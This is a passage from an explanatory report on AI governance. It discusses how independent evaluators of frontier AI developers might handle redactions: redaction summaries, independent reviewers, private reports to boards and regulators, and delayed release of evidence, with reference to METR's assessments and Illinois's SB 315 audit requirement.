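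From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A company could not quietly abandon such an audit without breaking the law. But a compliance audit checks whether a company followed the rules, so it could miss a danger that no rule covers.

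### Partial remedies for redaction

The easiest remedy is a redaction summary statement like the one in METR's assessment of four companies, because it can reveal that something important is missing without revealing what. It does little for readers who doubt the evaluator's judgement of what was important, and it does not cover documents the evaluator never received.

A company can also ask someone else to judge its redactions, as Anthropic did when METR (2026) reviewed its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR could be fairly impartial about the redactions because Anthropic had written the report. When the evaluator writes the report, a third party is needed to judge the redactions fairly. A column in Financial Express proposes letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication might cause harm. The public version would still include the evaluator's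 conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any material disagreement.

Such a reviewer would be hard to find. The person would have to understand the technical material, have no stake in the company and work quickly enough not to delay the report for months. Companies might also object to sharing their secrets with another outsider. If the company chose the reviewer, it could choose someone sympathetic. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would hold auditors to account under standards approved by the government. A body like that could also appoint reviewers for disputes over redactions, so that neither side chose the reviewer.

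Another option is to publish the conclusions and put the evidence in a private report, as METR did in its assessment of four companies. Evaluators can be blunter in private, and the company can fix problems without waiting for publication. But a private report does little good if its only readers are executives who already know about the problem and have decided to accept it. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A board can overrule the executives, and a regulator may be able to act even when the board won't. Everyone else sees only the public conclusions, so these need to be specific enough that later events could prove them wrong. METR's statement that monitoring varied in quality across the four companies would be hard to prove wrong.

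Delayed release suits secrets that lose their value over time. A flaw in a company's monitoring is much less useful to an attacker once the company has fixed it, and a training method stops being secret when rivals discover it. An evaluator could publish its conclusions immediately and the redacted evidence a year later. This would also discourage a company from redacting things just because they are embarrassing, since readers would eventually see what it had removed. The contract would need to set the release date in advance, because a company that could extend the delay would often find a reason to do so.

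However, evidence about risk can go out of date as quickly as trade secrets. METR expected part of its assessment of four companies to weaken within months. If it released the missing evidence in 2027, readers could check METR's judgement in March 2026 but would learn little about the agents in use by 2027. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers who study AI governance, recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. On that schedule, evidence released a year after a report would appear when at least four newer reports were already out, so it would help people judge the evaluator's record more than decide what to do about the newest models.
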